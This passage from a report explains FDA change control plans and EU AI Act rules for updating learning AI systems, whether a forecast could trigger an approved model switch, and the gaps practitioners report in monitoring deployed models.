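- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

An earlier version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains these parts in detail. The protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and updates. The manufacturer has to compare the modified device with both the original and the latest version, using test data kept separate from training. If a change fails the criteria and the failure can't be resolved, the manufacturer must record it and not release the change. The FDA also asks about plans to return devices to a previous version.

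The exemption applies only to changes the plan covers. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that other modifications can still require a new submission. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer has a plan to retrain a patient monitor so that it raises fewer false alarms without losing much sensitivity. The retrained model also predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions of a future state.

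*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The researchers found that manufacturers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and they suspect there are barriers to adoption that nobody has identified yet. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general.

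### The European rule

The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and credit-scoring models but not models that detect financial fraud. The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any substantial modification.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The description must cover the changes to the system and its performance, and explain how the system will continue to comply. The Act's general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes planned in the first assessment, so a planned switch between two stored models probably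 wouldn't count as one either.

The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026 for systems such as credit scoring and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

### Whether a forecast can trigger an approved change

The FDA asks manufacturers what will trigger retraining and gives three examples: a certain amount of new data, observed drift and a regular interval. None is a forecast, but the list isn't exhaustive, and regular retraining already allows a change without evidence of degradation. A manufacturer could therefore propose a forecast as a trigger, such as a rise in positive flu tests, and the FDA would decide whether to authorise it. Article 43(4) of the AI Act doesn't specify a trigger, so a provider could make a similar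 argument there.

The changed model still has to pass its tests on real data, which is easier for a returning condition than for a new one. A manufacturer can test a winter model on patient data from past winters, but it has no data from a future pandemic. Testing even the winter model could be difficult, because the FDA wants test results to represent current patients, and in October a model designed for January may do worse on those patients than the model it will replace. The manufacturer would need to specify in the plan which past data represent the forecast condition, and get the FDA to agree before the first switch.

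### What practitioners still lack

Many organisations don't yet have the basic elements of such a plan. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), collects problems from three workshops with more than 250 participants and from 87 papers. It focuses on generative AI but describes its concepts as relevant to other machine learning. It shows which problems practitioners raised, but not how common each one is.

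Participants said they lacked performance baselines and thresholds for deciding when a departure from those baselines requires action. They also lacked good labelled data to measure performance after deployment. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" An organisation that can't detect this will also struggle to test a forecast, because it can't tell whether the predicted degradation occurred.

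Participants were also unsure what to do after finding an anomaly, who was responsible for fixing it and how often to check a system. Some asked whether to check on a schedule or in response to events. Rao and colleagues found no agreed answers, partly because the right choice depends on how an organisation uses the model.

Preparation also takes money, staff and sometimes permission. One participant described waiting months for permission to run studies that were exempt from the rules on human subjects. A hospital with similar delays couldn't arrange faster labelling with two weeks' warning, so it would need to get permission before the season starts.

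Organisations that use another company's model have less control over the timing. Participants said that frequent vendor releases were hard to keep up with. An announced release date gives the customer time to test the new version, but only if the vendor provides early access or keeps the old version available. A related problem affects medical devices that use generative AI. Their manufacturers may need to monitor the general-purpose model underneath their own, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA raised this in a discussion paper that doesn't set policy, with comments due by 19 October 2026.
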